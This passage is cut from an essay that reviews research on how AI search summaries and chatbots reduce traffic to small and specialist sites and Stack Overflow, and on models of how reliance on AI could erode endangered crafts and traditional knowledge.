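English articles lost 242 views and those in other languages lost 21. The difference, 221 views, is 15 per cent of the English articles' original 1,458. But this method treats a loss of 21 views as equally small for an article with 153 readers and one with 1,458. In percentage terms, the other languages lost almost as much as English did, and this happened before Google brought summaries to the countries where most of their readers live. English articles kept 83.4 per cent of their views and the others kept 86.5 per cent. The ratio of the two is 0.965, a relative fall of 3.5 per cent for English. The February draft reported this smaller estimate as a check, and the October version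 uses the percentage method throughout.

The estimated fall still depends heavily on the comparison language. Measured against Japanese articles, English search visits fell by 16.53 per cent, because visits to the Japanese articles rose slightly over the same months. This comparison stops in July 2024, just before summaries reached Japan. It is unclear from the figures why Japanese readers behaved differently from German and French ones, so a fall of about 5 per cent is a reasonable but imprecise central estimate.

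The 5 per cent fall for Wikipedia and the 38 per cent fall in the experiment measure different things. Agarwal and Sen's figure covers only searches that triggered a summary. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's covers every search visit to the English articles, whether or not a summary appeared, and only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If summaries appear on 42 per cent of American searches and remove 38 per cent of those clicks, American search visits fall by 16 per cent. If readers elsewhere see no summaries, search visits from all readers fall by 40 per cent of that, or 6.4 per cent. This is close to the measured 5 per cent partly by luck, since summaries were probably less common in 2024 and reached Britain and India that August.

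Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could include an article only if Wikipedia had published search figures for it in both languages for each of the five months before the summaries arrived. Wikipedia withholds very small counts. An article about a little-known craft, with a few readers a month and no German version, could not have been in the sample.

### What a community's site might lose

Suppose a community runs an online dictionary of local plants and their uses, and search engines would send it 1,000 visits a month if AI summaries did not exist. At the average rate, 420 of those visits come from searches that now trigger a summary. If the summaries remove 38 per cent of those 420, the dictionary loses about 160 visits a month, or 16 per cent of its search traffic. If search supplies half of the dictionary's visits, its total traffic falls by 8 per cent.

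The least certain assumption is that searches leading to the dictionary trigger summaries at the average rate. That rate was 18 per cent in the March 2025 browsing data, which would make the loss about 7 per cent. Chapekis and colleagues found that longer queries and queries worded as questions were more likely to produce a summary, so someone asking what a plant is good for may be more likely to see one than the average searcher. Someone who types the dictionary's name will seldom see one. If every search that led to the dictionary triggered a summary, the loss would be the full 38 per cent.

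The calculation also assumes that 42 per cent of searches account for 42 per cent of visits. The two shares were close in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, because people without summaries clicked at similar rates on both kinds of search, but they may differ for a particular site. The calculation also assumes that the dictionary's readers behave like American desktop users. Community members who reach the site through a bookmark never see the results page, so summaries cannot stop them from visiting.

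Finally, a summary written entirely from other websites can satisfy the reader just as well as one that uses the dictionary, so withdrawing from Google's summaries, as British rules will allow, would not necessarily bring the visits back. If those websites describe the plant incorrectly, the reader gets the wrong account and does not see the dictionary page that would have corrected it.

### Sites that held steady or gained

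Some evidence suggests that AI summaries can increase activity on the sites they draw on. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares activity in Reddit's discussion communities before and after Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024. Google excludes Reddit's adult communities from these summaries but still lists them in ordinary results, so the study used 34,329 adult communities as a comparison for 70,683 general ones. Daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0 per cent relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4 per cent. Smaller communities gained most in proportion, with comments rising by 56 per cent in those with 239 to 2,080 subscribers, compared with 10 per cent in the largest.

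The three researchers attribute this to what people want to read. A summary can state a fact, so readers have less need to visit the page it came from. It cannot fully replace other people's advice and experience, and it may lead readers to a discussion they would not have found otherwise. In line with this, communities that depend on discussion gained 17.6 extra comments a day, compared with 7.7 for those that mainly supply facts. After Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, letting people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google, the discussion communities' lead in extra comments disappeared and their lead in extra commenters fell by 59 per cent.

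Adult communities are an odd comparison for the rest of Reddit. The general communities gained about 9.2 comments a day, and the adult ones lost 3.4. The study adds the gain and the loss to get its effect of 12.6, so more than a quarter of it comes from the decline of the comparison group. Anything else that favoured general communities after August 2024 would also count as an effect of summaries. The researchers checked several events from earlier in 2024, including Reddit's content deal with Google and its stock market listing, and found nothing that would explain the gain. But they counted comments, and a forum could gain commenters while losing people who only read.

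If the explanation is right, the effect on a tradition depends on what its site contains. A forum where basket makers compare techniques has something in common with the Reddit communities that gained. A word list or a table of planting dates is closer to Wikipedia, because a summary can copy the one line the reader wanted.

Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024) of King's College London found no fall in Wikipedia use after ChatGPT's launch. In *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, they tracked page views, visitors, edits and editors in 12 languages from January 2021 to January 2024. Six of the languages, including Amharic and Tigrinya, are spoken mainly in countries where ChatGPT was unavailable for most or all of that time. The other six included Swahili and Urdu, which have many speakers but few Wikipedia articles. Page views and visitors increased after the launch, but by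 less in the languages where people could use ChatGPT, so ChatGPT may have slowed Wikipedia's growth.

The data end before Google launched AI Overviews, so they are evidence about chatbots only. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has since reported a fall of about 8 per cent in human page views in 2025 and blamed generative AI and social media, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Simperl says in King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) that AI developers' crawlers are also putting a heavy load on Wikipedia's servers. A site can therefore lose readers while its running costs go up.

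Part of any decline may have begun before AI. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared posts in 26 Reddit communities where people ask for information with posts in 90 hobby communities of similar size, over the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers then repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Posting in the two groups was already diverging, at rates comparable to every published estimate of ChatGPT's effect. The largest fall, 18 per cent in communities for idle curiosity, matched the trend from before the launch. Falling traffic to a website is therefore weak evidence that AI summaries draw readers away, unless somebody has checked how traffic was changing beforehand.

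### Small and specialist sites

Wikipedia and Reddit are so well known that people can go to them without a search engine, but sites about endangered traditions seldom are. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, examined the desktop browsing of more than a million Americans in 2022 and 2023. They compared 2,041 people who had started using a chatbot at least weekly with people who had not started yet. The chatbot users searched as much as before for about five months, and then their searches fell by 21.7 per cent relative to their earlier average.

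Their total browsing hardly changed, but small sites received less of it. The researchers sorted websites by traffic and divided them into four groups, each with a quarter of all visits. The top group contained seven sites and the bottom group about 4.5 million. Traffic to the bottom group fell by 41.8 per cent, while traffic to the 500 largest sites did not fall significantly. This is partly because people typed fewer questions into search engines but kept typing the names of websites they already knew. A reader who has never heard of the plant dictionary can find it only by asking a question, so the dictionary depends on the kind of search that declined.

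This is the most worrying result for small sites, but it concerns people who took up chatbots very early and may differ from later users. The 4.5 million sites include shops and abandoned blogs as well as community archives. By contrast, *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used browsing records from 2019 to 2024 and, according to Zhang, Cui and Zhang, found that people visited more distinct websites after taking up AI. Both results could be true if people briefly visit a wider range of sites but load fewer pages from the smallest.

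Among publishers, too, the smallest seem to have lost the most search traffic. Neowin, a technology news site, reports figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits from Google search fell over two years by 60 per cent for small publishers, 47 per cent for medium-sized ones and 22 per cent for large ones. These figures have no comparison group, so they include the effects of other changes in online publishing.

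The closest evidence on heritage comes from Downs and Unitt, who studied 100 British cultural organisations. Estimated search traffic to the organisations' websites was 10 per cent lower in January to July 2025 than a year earlier. Traffic fell for 80 of them, compared with three in the same months of 2024. Most of the decline came after March 2025, when Google began to show summaries for more searches about entertainment and travel. Visitor information, introductory articles and some online collections lost the most traffic, while pages about events and exhibitions lost less.

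The pattern is consistent with the experiment, but the estimate is rough. The traffic numbers come from a marketing company's model rather than the organisations' own records. The same organisations had gained 30 per cent the year before, so some of the fall may be a return to normal. The consultancy also sells advice on the problem it describes, and its list includes the British Museum and Tate, which are far larger than a community archive. British charities have described something similar. PPC Land reports that Blood Cancer UK's steepest losses were on its most specialised clinical pages, while its online forum grew. Those pages most resemble a specialist archive's entries on a single plant or technique, but a charity's account of its own traffic cannot show what caused the losses.

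No published study appears to have measured visits to an endangered tradition's own site. A single site would be hard to study because it gets so few visits. One school project or newspaper article that sent a few hundred people to the plant dictionary could hide its estimated loss of 160 visits a month. Researchers would have to pool the records of many such sites, with their owners' agreement.

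## What happens to the knowledge of small trades and professions?

A trade can survive losing its websites' readers as long as newcomers still learn from the people who do the work. Small trades depend heavily on this teaching, and a few retirements can end it. Programming is not a small trade, but it offers better evidence about AI's effects than any craft does, because programmers taught each other in public for years and left a record of their questions.

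### Why a manual is not enough

A manual holds the part of a trade that its practitioners can put into words, such as measurements, materials and the order of the steps. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, collects the classic arguments that this part is never enough. He cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who held that complete instructions would cost too much to write and that readers need judgement and dexterity to follow any instructions. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that apprentices also unconsciously pick up rules "not explicitly known to the master himself". If Polanyi was right, a longer manual would not help, because masters cannot write down rules they are unaware of following.

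Office professions have tacit knowledge too. Ide's example is investment banking, where juniors fill in financial models by a standard procedure. Seniors know which model suits the deal and notice when a figure looks wrong. Juniors learn this by watching what happens to their own work.

Ide also cites Emanuel and colleagues (2026), who studied engineers at a large American company as it closed its offices and later ordered staff back. Younger engineers received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code. Other employers were more likely to poach them, which suggests they had gained skills that were useful beyond the company.

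In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that nuclear weapons design depends on knowledge held by people rather than in equations or diagrams. If design stopped and nobody trained successors, the weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, and anyone who started again would partly have to reinvent them. Experts had underestimated this kind of skill from the beginning. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

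People skilled in a related craft can sometimes reconstruct a lost method from old tools and finished pieces, though this takes time and failed attempts.

### The Red List of Endangered Crafts

Heritage Crafts, a British charity, keeps a Red List that ranks crafts by how likely they are to reach the next generation. The first edition, *The Radcliffe Red List of Endangered Crafts* (2017), defined a heritage craft as a practice that needs manual skill and an understanding of traditional materials, designs and techniques, and that people have practised for at least two successive generations. It counted a craft as viable if enough craftspeople remained to pass it on.

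For the 2025 edition, researchers contacted more than 900 organisations and individuals between September 2024 and May 2025, according to Practical Boat Owner's *The Red List*. They asked about each craft's history and techniques, its number of skilled makers and trainees, and threats such as energy costs. The researchers also consider the average age of makers and the opportunities to learn, according to Benchpeg's *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions*, a press release about an earlier edition. They place each craft in one of four categories: extinct in the United Kingdom, critically endangered, endangered or currently viable. A craft with forty makers in their sixties and no trainees may therefore be in more danger than one with ten makers and four trainees.

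The 2025 Red List of Endangered Crafts covers 285 crafts. IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025) lists 72 as critically endangered, 93 as endangered and 115 as viable, which leaves five extinct. No more crafts had become extinct since the 2023 edition.

The share of listed crafts that are endangered or critically endangered has risen from 50 per cent in 2019 to 58 per cent, but this rise does not measure how fast crafts are declining. In 2019 the Heritage Crafts Association, as the charity was then known, listed 36 of 212 crafts as critically endangered and 70 as endangered (HCA, 2019). The list has since grown by 73 crafts, and researchers who look for threatened crafts will find more of them. Of the 36 critically endangered crafts in 2019, 16 were new entries.

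The 2019 edition added paper mould and deckle making to the extinct category because the last practitioner, Ron MacDonald, had died in 2017. Moulds and deckles are the frames on which papermakers form sheets by hand. The edition also took sieve and riddle making off the extinct list after somebody revived it. Neither change had anything to do with AI. Half the listed crafts were already endangered or critically endangered three years before ChatGPT appeared, and a craft in that position mainly needs customers and people who can afford to train.

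### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions, vote on the answers and add corrections. The first studies to measure AI's effect on the site compared the months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less reason or less opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered mathematics, which early ChatGPT handled poorly. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the other sites. The raw number of posts fell from around 60,000 a week to 40,000. The researchers regard 25 per cent as a lower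 bound, since some people on the comparison sites were using ChatGPT too.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a fall, using a different method. They used the traffic of other popular websites to estimate what Stack Overflow's would have been, and found that it lost about a million visitors a day, or 12 per cent. Questions on its 50 most popular topics also fell compared with the same months a year earlier. Programming communities on Reddit that covered the same topics showed no decline, which Burtch and colleagues attribute to stronger social ties on Reddit, where people come for company as well as answers.

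The two studies differ on who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts still asking questions were older on average, and concluded that newer users were leaving. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that first-time posters cut back least, by about 8 per cent, whereas people with between one and a hundred earlier posts cut back by more than a fifth. Part of the difference may come from how each team defined new users. Someone who opened an account in 2015 and first posted in 2023 has an old account but no earlier posts.

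The site has since almost emptied. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, gives the monthly counts from Stack Overflow's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

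The number of questions had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed, and many programmers blame the site for closing questions quickly and treating beginners roughly. If that earlier decline, which averaged about 7 per cent a year, had continued, the site would have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The database omits deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

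### Which questions disappeared

Easy questions declined first. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied more than two million questions posted between 2020 and 2025 and used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 of them. Basic questions fell from 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT to under 7 per cent three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Topics that had few questions before ChatGPT gained share, and the most common topics lost share.

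Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge "persists", but they measured shares of a shrinking total. Applying their percentages to the monthly counts above gives about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of roughly 86 per cent. Basic questions fell by about 99 per cent. Questions on rare topics probably also fell, but more slowly than those on common ones.

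People who used to answer questions online are also answering fewer. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) grouped users by whether they had mostly asked or mostly answered questions in the year before ChatGPT's release. In the year after, the first group asked fewer questions and the second gave fewer answers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues saw the same among experienced users and suggest that a smaller audience makes answering less rewarding. If that is right, experienced people in a trade can stop teaching because fewer people are asking, even when they would have been glad to carry on.

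### What a private answer leaves behind

A programmer who gets a good answer from an AI system usually solves the problem sooner than they would have on Stack Overflow. But the answer stays in their chat history, where the next person with the same problem can't find it. KIberblick points out that a public thread came with a date, other people's objections and sometimes a note that the solution stopped working in a later version. In a team, five people may ask the same question and get five slightly different answers, none of which reaches the shared notes.

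Beginners also used to learn by reading other people's questions, often ones they would not have known to ask. A chatbot that answers only what the user types does not show them these questions.

Some of the knowledge may survive, because the company that runs the chatbot may keep the exchange and learn from it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe this as a shift of knowledge from public to private hands. The company gains material that competitors and the public cannot see, while the open text available to train future models stops growing.

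Stack Overflow's head of community argues, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the loss of the knowledge itself. AI companies train their models on the site's answers, so a programmer may still be reading a volunteer's solution without knowing it. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Stack Overflow reports that 64 per cent of respondents visit the site less for simple questions, while 16 per cent visit more to check the sources of AI answers.

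This is a fair description of the old answers, but it does not explain where answers about next year's software will come from if fewer than a thousand people a month ask questions in public. Models can learn a good deal from documentation and code, but nobody yet knows whether that will be enough. The company has also launched a service, still in beta, on which AI agents share and check solutions.

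Programmers' public exchanges outside Stack Overflow have changed too. In *Coding Alone?*, Jiang (2026) followed about 38,000 freelance developers on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, from 2019 to 2025. Before mid-2022, developers who produced more than usual in a quarter also tended to review more code and comment more on other people's projects. Afterwards that link was about 44 per cent weaker. Among 237 survey respondents, the change followed the date each person started using AI tools, which makes a general shift in working habits a less likely cause. Requests for information and help with errors weakened more than contact with new people.

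A small trade's forum may do better than Stack Overflow if its members know each other, as the Reddit comparison suggests. AI may also give clock repairers and piano tuners poorer answers than it gives programmers, because there is much less text online about their trades, so they have more reason to keep asking people. But a forum that gets ten questions a week can't lose many of them before its experts stop checking it.

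### When software does the beginner's work

In many professions, beginners do routine work in exchange for training, and AI is now doing some of that work. Ide built a mathematical model of the consequences. Each person in the model lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Every project needs one expert and a fixed amount of routine work, *N*. Machines can do part of this work, *I*, and novices do the rest, so each expert who runs a project hires *N* − *I* novices. A novice who works beside an expert acquires exactly that expert's skill and passes it on in the next period.

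Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each project needs one expert and five novices. Only 20 experts can run projects, and in the model these are the 20 best, because novices want to learn from them. The next generation is therefore trained entirely by the top 20. Then a machine takes over one novice's work on every project. Each project now needs four novices, so 25 experts can run projects. All 100 novices still have jobs, and output rises immediately because the machine does its tasks better than the novice did and five more experts are working. But 20 of the novices now learn from the experts ranked 21st to 25th and will become weaker teachers themselves.

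In the long run, skills in the model follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of experts above skill level *q* is proportional to *q* raised to the power −α. The weakest expert who still trains anyone has (*N* − *I*) to the power 1/α times the skill of the weakest expert overall, and each generation's skills grow by that factor. If α is 2, the factor is about 2.24 with five novices per expert and 2 with four novices. If a generation lasts 30 years, going from five novices to four lowers growth from about 2.7 to 2.3 per cent a year.

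In the model, novices would pay to keep their places with the best experts, but they have no savings and cannot borrow, because a lender can neither inspect nor seize a skill. The most they can do is work for nothing, and automation makes that work less valuable.

The model is more hopeful if software also cuts the time experts spend supervising, because the best of them can then run more projects and train more people. Skill also spreads faster when technology creates new work for novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, perhaps because the time savings are still modest.

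That evidence comes from several employment studies, published between 2024 and 2026, that compare age groups and occupations. Employment of junior workers has been weaker, relative to others, in the occupations most exposed to AI. In one of the studies, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) call this "seniority-biased" change, meaning that AI replaces beginners' work and makes experts' judgement more valuable. Because the studies compare employment, they show fewer openings for trainees but not that anyone became less skilled. They also do not follow the juniors who missed out. Ide cites press reports that some graduates are joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them, as his model predicts.

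The model fits banks and law firms better than workshops. It assumes that every expert needs more than one novice, but a mould maker working alone may need none. If software takes over such a maker's drawings, orders and accounts, it may remove the only work a beginner could have done in return for lessons. The model also assumes that a novice always becomes as good as the teacher, which makes passing on a skill look easier than it is.

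### Capturing what experts know

Employers and craft bodies try to keep experts' knowledge by interviewing them, filming them or paying someone to learn from them.

A recorded interview preserves what an expert can put into words, such as the names of tools and materials, the reasons for a choice and the history of the trade. Interviewers usually learn more by asking about one job that went wrong than by asking how the work is done, because recalling a specific job brings back details that a general description leaves out. The interview will still miss the rules that, as Polanyi described, experts follow without knowing them.

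Film records some of a maker's skill, including the order of movements, the pace and the angle of the hands. If the maker comments on the film afterwards, they can explain decisions that passed too quickly to explain at the time. But a viewer cannot feel how hard the maker is pressing or smell when a glue is ready, and the film can't correct the viewer's mistakes.

An apprenticeship preserves the most knowledge, because the expert sees and corrects the learner's errors. It is also slow, and it needs an expert who is still fit to teach and a trainee who can live on the pay. Ide's novices paid for their training by working for little, a system that shuts out anyone without other support. Grants can remove that barrier. The website of the charity Heritage Crafts offers training bursaries, an Endangered Crafts Fund and a service for finding jobs and training, alongside its *Categories of risk*.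 A craft with one elderly maker should probably be filmed as well as taught to an apprentice, because the apprentice might give up when it is too late to film the maker.

In professions where people work on screens, knowledge can be captured simply by writing it down. KIberblick advises teams to record any solution that took more than five minutes to get from an AI system, and to ask questions about open-source software in the project's public forum. Stack Overflow sells companies a product that collects employees' knowledge and has experts check it, but that knowledge stays inside the company, where others in the trade can't see it.

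### Can AI tools teach novices?

AI tools may help beginners more than they hurt them. In experiments reviewed by Jiang, AI assistants helped software developers complete more tasks and made customer support staff more productive, with the largest gains among the less experienced. ChatGPT also cut the time professional writers spent on a task and narrowed the gap in quality between weaker and stronger writers. A beginner who does useful work sooner may also find it easier to get hired.

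These experiments measured what people produced while they had the tool. To find out what they had learned, researchers would have to test them without it against similar people who had trained without it. The study by Kim and colleagues gives one reason for caution. After ChatGPT's release, people who had mostly asked questions on Stack Overflow began to post more answers, and these came to resemble an AI model's answers to the same questions. Askers accepted a smaller share of these users' answers than before. AI let these users answer more questions but did not make them as good at it as the regular experts.

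Programmers still learn from each other. In the 2026 survey, 70 per cent said they ask an AI for answers, and 72 per cent said they turn to the people they work with for specific answers. The survey reached more than 30,000 people, mostly through a site they had reason to like, so it may understate how far others have moved to AI.

The most promising use of software in a craft may be teaching what the manuals already contain. A mould maker with time for one apprentice could perhaps take two if both arrived already knowing the drawings, the arithmetic and the names of the parts. This would be a small-scale example of Ide's hopeful case. A craft charity could test it by giving the software to some of its bursary holders and comparing how long apprentices with and without it need at the bench.

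## Could reliance on AI make a tradition disappear altogether?

A tradition can lose readers, trainees and some of its best teachers and still survive. In Ide's model of novices and experts, automation slows the growth of skill but doesn't end it. Whether the losses continue until nothing is left depends on how the remaining people respond. Some may make an effort to learn what others neglect, and some may give up because everyone around them has. Since 2024, several researchers have built mathematical models of this choice. The models identify conditions that would lead to knowledge collapse, but they can't show that those conditions hold in any particular village or trade.

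### When the cheaper source leaves out the rare

If people switch to an easier source that covers only common knowledge, rare knowledge declines first. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulated this with 25 learners. He represented everything there is to know about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge near the middle and rare knowledge in the two tails. In each round, a learner can take a random sample from the whole curve, which stands for work such as reading a full book or searching an archive; take a sample from an AI system, which requires less effort; or learn nothing. The AI system covers only the part of the curve within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, so it leaves out about 42 per cent of the curve.

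The 100 most recent samples, whoever took them, make up the public's picture of the subject. Peterson measures how far this picture is from the true curve using the Hellinger distance, √(½∫(√*p* − √*q*)² d*x*), where *p* and *q* are the heights of the two curves at each point. The distance is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Learners earn more if their sample moves the public picture closer to the truth, and they judge each source by the previous round's results. They have a reason to resist the narrowing, because rare knowledge becomes more valuable once everyone else neglects it. But every ten rounds, a new generation takes over and assumes that the existing picture covers everything there is to know. From then on, even full-price samples come from the narrower range.

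After nine generations, the distance between public beliefs and the truth was 0.09 when the AI sample cost as much as a full one, 0.22 when it was 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50 per cent cheaper. Peterson says the 20 per cent discount left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. Dividing 0.22 by 0.09 gives 2.4, so he probably used unrounded figures. His figure for the 50 per cent discount, 3.2 times, does not match his distances, which give about 4.4. The 20 per cent is a difference in price, not the AI system's error rate, and the 2.3 compares distances between curves, not how often people are wrong.

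The result depends heavily on two settings. If the AI system covers everything within two standard deviations, or about 95 per cent of the curve, cheap AI does very little harm. Without new generations, public knowledge loses its tails but does not keep narrowing.

Of the simulation's settings, generational change most resembles an endangered tradition. Someone who grows up in a village where people still use five wild plants may not suspect that their great-grandparents used fifty. The simulation probably understates the danger in another way, because any learner who makes the full effort can still sample everything the previous generation knew. In a real tradition, the death of a knowledge holder can make that impossible.

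### Learning as a by-product

Peterson's learners earn something by adding to public knowledge, but most people learn things for their own use. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model built around this difference, which distinguishes general knowledge from context-specific knowledge. In farming, general knowledge would include how pests behave in a district, and context-specific knowledge would include what is wrong with one field this week. A farmer who works out the problem in the field also learns a little about pests in general, and the neighbours pick it up. The farmer benefits from the healthy crop but gets no reward for what the neighbours learn.

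AI advice replaces some of the learning farmers do about their own fields. If a chatbot diagnoses a field, the farmer has less reason to study it, and the neighbours learn less too. The district's general knowledge then shrinks, which makes studying a field less useful to the next farmers, so they study even less.

Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into "islands", communities that share general knowledge internally but not with each other. They measure an island's general knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is high when the island's best estimate of how things work has little uncertainty. From one period to the next, *X* changes as follows:

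1/*X*(t+1) = 1/(*X*(t) + λ·*I*·*e*) + Σ²

Here *e* is the effort each person puts into learning, *I* is the size of the island and λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort adds. Σ² is how much the world changes in a period, for example through new pests. Suppose *X* is 4 and the period's learning adds 1. Uncertainty, which is 1/*X*, falls from 0.25 to 0.2. If Σ² is 0.1, uncertainty then rises to 0.3, so *X* ends at about 3.3 and the community knows less than it did at the start, despite what it learned.

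Whether *X* can fall to zero depends on how sharply people cut their effort when learning becomes less rewarding. In the model, the burden of effort *e* is *e*^α/α. A 1 per cent fall in the reward for effort leads people to cut their effort by 1 per cent if α is 2, and by about 5 per cent if α is 1.2.

Suppose *X* is already close to zero and then halves. The reward for effort is proportional to √*X* at that point, so it falls by 29 per cent. People keep up 71 per cent of their earlier effort if α is 2, but only 18 per cent if α is 1.2. According to the equation, the effort needed to hold a very small *X* steady is proportional to *X*², so a quarter of the earlier effort is now enough. *X* therefore recovers if α is 2 and continues towards zero if α is 1.2. The effort people make and the effort needed fall at the same rate when α is 1.25, so collapse is stable (a community near zero slides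 back there) only when α is below 1.25.

When α is below 1.25, an island can have a tipping point. If its general knowledge starts above that point, it settles at a high level, and if it starts below, it falls to zero. More accurate AI advice raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy the high level no longer exists and every island's general knowledge falls to zero. When α is above 1.25, more accurate advice still lowers the level at which an island settles, but an island with any general knowledge can recover from a shock.

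The assumption that knowledge is passed on as a by-product of other activities closely fits some traditions, such as the knowledge of wild plants in the Walser villages, which nobody had to set out to preserve. It fits the healers of northwestern Amazonia badly, because they train specifically to carry their tradition on.

Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that context-specific advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge, which is harder to apply to small traditions. A farmer who knows nothing about local pests can follow a chatbot's advice to buy a particular insecticide, and the insecticide may work. Local knowledge could then disappear without making the farmer's decisions worse. If the chatbot never drew on that knowledge, its advice wouldn't get worse either, so nobody would notice the loss from its answers.

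### Why small communities are more exposed

When each person makes the same effort, a large island gains more general knowledge than a small one because its size multiplies that effort. It also has a lower tipping point and can withstand more accurate AI advice without collapsing completely. But for very large islands, the accuracy that causes complete collapse rises only with the logarithm of size, so each tenfold increase in size raises it by the same amount.

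Some invented numbers, which do not come from the paper, show how much size can matter. Let *a* stand for λ·*I*·*e*, the general knowledge that the whole island adds in a period, and let Σ² be 0.1. If effort never changes, *X* settles at (−*a* + √(*a*² + 40*a*))/2. In the model, a judgement about how things work is good if it falls within one unit of the truth. The chance of this is 2Φ(√*X*) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows what happens when effort halves in a large community and in one a hundredth its size:

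| Community | *a* | Settled *X* | Chance of a good judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, full effort | 10 | 6.18 | 98.7% |
| Large, half effort | 5 | 5.00 | 97.5% |
| Small, full effort | 0.1 | 0.95 | 67.1% |
| Small, half effort | 0.05 | 0.68 | 59.1% |

The chance of a good judgement falls by about one percentage point in the large community and by eight in the small one. In the full model, people would then respond to the loss. The reward for effort is proportional to the chance of a good judgement, so it falls by 1 per cent in the large community and by 12 per cent in the small one. If α were 1.2 and nothing else changed, the 12 per cent fall would lead people in the small community to cut their effort nearly in half again.

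Small communities can lose skills without any AI. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, used archaeological and historical evidence to argue that Tasmanian societies lost a series of valuable skills and technologies over about 8,000 years. In his explanation, most learners fall a little short of the best maker they copy and only a few surpass them, so the more people try, the more likely it is that someone surpasses the best maker. *Model 9*, a tutorial that reproduces his reasoning, gives the example of fishhooks, which are hard to make and easily lost when few people can make them well. Tasmania was cut off from other societies, whereas most endangered traditions today have neighbours who could help to revive a skill. But those neighbours also offer the schools and jobs that draw learners away.

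AI could also make islands larger. An AI summary that accurately reports a tradition's general knowledge to people who could not otherwise reach it does the same job as a shared archive. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, better pooling of general knowledge always makes people better off, and the harm comes from advice tailored to the individual. Few AI summaries currently help small traditions in this way, because AI systems often omit or misdescribe them.

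It also matters whether one global AI system or local sources pool people's knowledge. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who form beliefs partly by listening to others, mostly in their own group, and partly by listening to an AI system that learns from everyone's beliefs. If the system retrains too quickly, it learns from opinions it has already shaped, and no choice of training weights reliably makes beliefs more accurate. Giving a minority's views extra weight can help when the groups mix a fair amount, but it can backfire when they are highly segregated. In the model, local sources that specialise in a topic, such as community websites, always improve beliefs, and replacing them with one global system makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. The paper does not prove that this would be a small group's topic, though majority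 views already carry extra weight in such a system.

### People who go on learning and teaching

In Acemoglu and colleagues' main model, everyone learns for their own benefit. Hollis Robbins replies in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out people whose main work is passing on knowledge. She cites the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who found that in every human population studied, roughly a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still economically productive. Many of them teach children and grandchildren. AI advice does not weaken their reasons for teaching, because they are not teaching to solve a problem of their own.

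If the equation includes such people, general knowledge still has a source when everyone else stops learning, so *X* can no longer settle at zero. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the same thing for a steady supply of new knowledge generated by AI. With the invented numbers above, if elders contribute *a* = 0.02 and nobody else contributes anything, the chance of a good judgement settles near 49 per cent. Without the elders, it would fall from 67 per cent to about 51 per cent after ten periods and 24 per cent after a hundred, and would keep falling.

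Robbins is right about the zero point, but her remedy depends on elders who know the tradition and young people who are there to learn it. Every population has grandmothers, but the brick maker described earlier had no successor, and Attapadi's children were away at school. In an endangered tradition, the elders' contribution drops to zero when they die unless someone has learned enough to replace them.

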